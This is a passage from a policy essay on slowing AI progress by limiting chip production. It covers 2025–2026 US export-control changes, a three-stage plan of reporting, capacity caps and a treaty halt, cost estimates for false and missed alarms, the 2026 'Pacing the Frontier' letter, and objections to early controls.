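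Most of the changes that followed loosened or postponed controls. In November 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025) suspended for one year a rule on affiliates of blacklisted companies. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it easier to approve certain chip exports to China. In April, BIS (2026) postponed a deadline in the foundry rule only days before it was due.

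The November 2026 rule ended the gap for chips. National Law Review points out that the government had dropped the AI Diffusion Rule 18 months earlier without replacing it. The three days between the new rule's filing and its taking effect are therefore a poor measure of how long the decision took. If the world's AI compute kept growing at the rate Epoch AI measured, it grew almost tenfold between December 2024 and November 2026. Equipment controls still depend on Congress passing the defence act that contains the MATCH Act.

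None of the actions in this record responded to a measurement of AI-accelerated chip production. The bills had stalled for more than a year until a scandal over Nvidia's chief executive drew attention to the company's sales in China, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. With a written trigger, officials who did not act on it would have to explain why in public, though politics would still affect the decision.

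### A three-stage plan

The plan below is one example of such a procedure. Its thresholds are illustrative, and a government would need to test them against past data before adopting them.

| | Reporting | Capacity limits | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | None; it starts now | For two quarters in a row, newly added compute doubles in under six months and fabs produce clearly more per machine | AI does most chip research without people and growth speeds up further despite the limits, or inspectors cannot account for enough chips for a dangerous training run |
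| Measure | Companies report chip output, design times and chip locations | Governments cap yearly output in computing power and freeze deliveries of lithography machines at their current rate | Fabs stop starting wafers for AI chips, and inspectors monitor all large data centres |
| Who acts | The US Commerce Department, partly under existing powers, and its counterparts abroad | Congress, together with Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands | The same governments and China, under a treaty |
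| Review | Every year | Every six months | Every three months |
| End | After five years unless renewed | After one year unless renewed | In steps, by joint decision |

Reporting does not need a trigger because the later stages depend on its data. It would cover the six indicators of AI's role in chip production and give officials a record of normal years to compare with an unusual one.

New computing capacity has recently doubled about every nine months, and a shortage of fabs makes a six-month doubling time hard to reach. A doubling time below six months would suggest that chips or factories had changed significantly. The second condition guards against mistaking an investment boom for such a change.

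Requiring two readings also reduces false alarms. If one indicator has a 10% chance of a false alarm each quarter, the chance of at least one in a year is 34%. Requiring two independent indicators to give the signal in the same quarter cuts that to about 4%. Real indicators are not fully independent, because a new chip generation could affect both. Waiting for a second quarter of data makes the reading more reliable but delays action by three months, during which compute keeps growing.

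Triggers based on compute are also easier to apply than triggers based on what AI can do. Barnett and colleagues (2025) rated compute thresholds as technically ready and capability thresholds as needing significant work. The condition for a halt is therefore the least precise part of the plan. A panel of technical experts could judge whether it has been met, but governments should appoint the panel and give it access to companies before they need its judgment.

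A trigger for action can go out of date. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Ansari notes that the law allows updates but contains no formula for them, while the compute used to train leading systems has doubled about every six months. Regulators reviewing the threshold have to decide whether to raise it so that it covers only the largest systems, or lower it so that it still covers models of the same capability as better algorithms reduce the compute needed to train them.

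The plan would need a law, passed in advance, that takes effect once officials confirm the trigger has been met. The law should also specify who confirms the readings. An independent statistical office would be a better choice than the department that negotiates trade deals, because that department might delay an awkward finding.

The default when nobody decides matters as much as the trigger. The affiliates rule was due to return automatically on 9 November 2026 unless the bureau extended its suspension. Under the plan, by contrast, capacity limits lapse unless a government makes the case for them again every year. A halt with a fixed end date would be risky, because each country could prepare to race on the day it expired.

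### The cost of a wrong decision

A false alarm does little harm at the reporting stage, where companies lose some staff time and have to trust a government with trade secrets, but the harm rises steeply at later stages. If companies sell ten million AI processors a year at $30,000 each, a needless six-month halt delays or destroys $150 billion in sales, and a cap that cuts output by a fifth for the same period affects $30 billion. These figures exclude the value customers would have gotten from using the chips, and they assume the fabs stay ready to restart.

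A missed alarm lets compute build up. If the doubling time falls from 12 months to six and nobody responds for a year, the stock quadruples instead of doubling. A later production cap would not remove the extra chips or any dangerous model trained on them.

A simple calculation compares the two errors. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the loop is really accelerating, and that a halt would prevent all the harm if it is. The halt is then worth its $150 billion cost only if a missed alarm would do at least $1.35 trillion of damage:

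0.9 × $150 billion = 0.1 × $1.35 trillion

The corresponding figure for the cap is $270 billion. If the measure would prevent only half the harm, both figures double. Nobody can reliably estimate the damage from a missed alarm, and people who fear human extinction will put it far above either figure. The calculation still helps to order the stages, because a cheap measure can be worthwhile on much weaker evidence than an expensive one.

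### What the 2026 calls for pacing ask for

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They said that society may need "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026) and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* stresses that the letter does not call for a stop or a pause. The blogger thezvi supports the request in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and likewise reads it as preparation for future coordination.

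The signatories want governments to organise this because a company that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors, a problem described in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made more specific proposals in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first of these.

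The letter's request and Amodei's three steps are mainly about how fast companies develop AI, which concerns the software loop more directly than chip production. The request does not mention chip production, and none of the three steps sets a limit on it. An outside evaluator at Anthropic could see how much AI research Claude does, but not how many wafers TSMC starts. If developers agreed to slow down while chip production kept growing, any of them could later leave the agreement with far more compute than it started with. The reporting stage of the plan would fit the letter's request, because it would create some of the missing tools without changing the pace of development.

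### The case for waiting

Early limits would rest on uncertain forecasts, because the hardware loop might never accelerate. The limits would also hold back medical research and other useful work. The people who would have benefited are harder to identify than the victims of an accident, so governments may give them too little weight.

Controls aimed at AI can also harm other industries. China makes about two thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and household electronics. Hindustan Times warns that a ban on most DUV machines would stop China from expanding this production. ASML and other toolmakers would lose Chinese revenue that helps pay for their research. Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market has already risen from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026.

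That growth is a problem for Barnett's advice, because a broad equipment ban could speed it up and eventually create the second supply chain he wants to avoid. But delay also lets China import more lithography machines. It imported about 90 immersion machines a year in 2024 and 2025, according to ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*. By the rough estimate used earlier for 7-nanometre chips, one year's imports could print almost 200,000 wafers a month if Chinese fabs used every machine for them. Most of the machines go to other work, and only about 40% of the chips made this way are usable, but the capacity remains available for years. This strengthens the case for restricting lithography machines before etching tools.

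Controls can also outlast their purpose because agencies hire staff to run them and protected companies lobby to keep them. A control written into law is harder to remove than one issued by an agency. An expiry date like the one in the MATCH Act helps, but Congress can renew a law out of habit. Each renewal should therefore require a published account of what the measure achieved and what it cost.

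Progress could also build up during a limit on chip production and arrive all at once when the limit ends. Suppose the stock of compute is 1 unit, fabs added half of it in the past year, and governments then halt production for three years. If designers keep improving chip designs 1.6-fold a year, the first chips after the halt will be about four times as fast as the last ones before it. If fabs then made as many chips a year as before, they would add about 2 units in the first year, tripling the stock. Companies could also immediately use the new chips to run algorithms that had improved for three years.

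After four years, the total would still be only about 3, compared with 16 if there had been no halt and compute had doubled every year. The designs would also probably improve less than this, because designers learn from chips they have made and tested. But a threefold jump in a year leaves little time to adjust, so governments should lift a halt gradually. Capping the first year's production at half of what the fabs could make would let the stock double instead of triple. Like any production cap, it would have to limit computing power, not the number of chips.

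These objections are strongest against caps and halts, and weaker against registers, inspections and research on monitoring, which do not take chips away from anyone. Such preparation could make a later limit easier to impose, including an unwise one, but it would also give governments the evidence to choose a narrower limit or decide that none is needed.

### Whether AI could speed up the response

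The technology that accelerates chip production could also accelerate oversight. AI could compare wafer logs with memory deliveries, read licence applications or look for new building sites in satellite images. Barnett and colleagues suggest automated auditors, which are AI systems that check a company's work and report violations without showing its secrets to people. They give the idea a low readiness rating.

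Faster responses would help, but only to a limited extent. In the earlier example of a 30-month response delay, detection and decision took nine months together. If AI halved that time, compute would grow 4.4-fold before the measure had any effect, instead of 5.7-fold. Passing the law in advance would do more, reducing growth to 3.4-fold, and doing both would reduce it to 2.6-fold. AI cannot shorten a notice period or recall chips already on their way to a data centre.

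Governments that do not trust each other would also have to trust an automated auditor. If an American company built it, Chinese officials would worry that it overlooked American violations or passed on Chinese secrets. The inspected companies might also use AI to produce false records that look consistent. Each government could run its own auditor on the same sealed logs and send inspectors wherever the results differed, but people would still have to count some wafers by hand.
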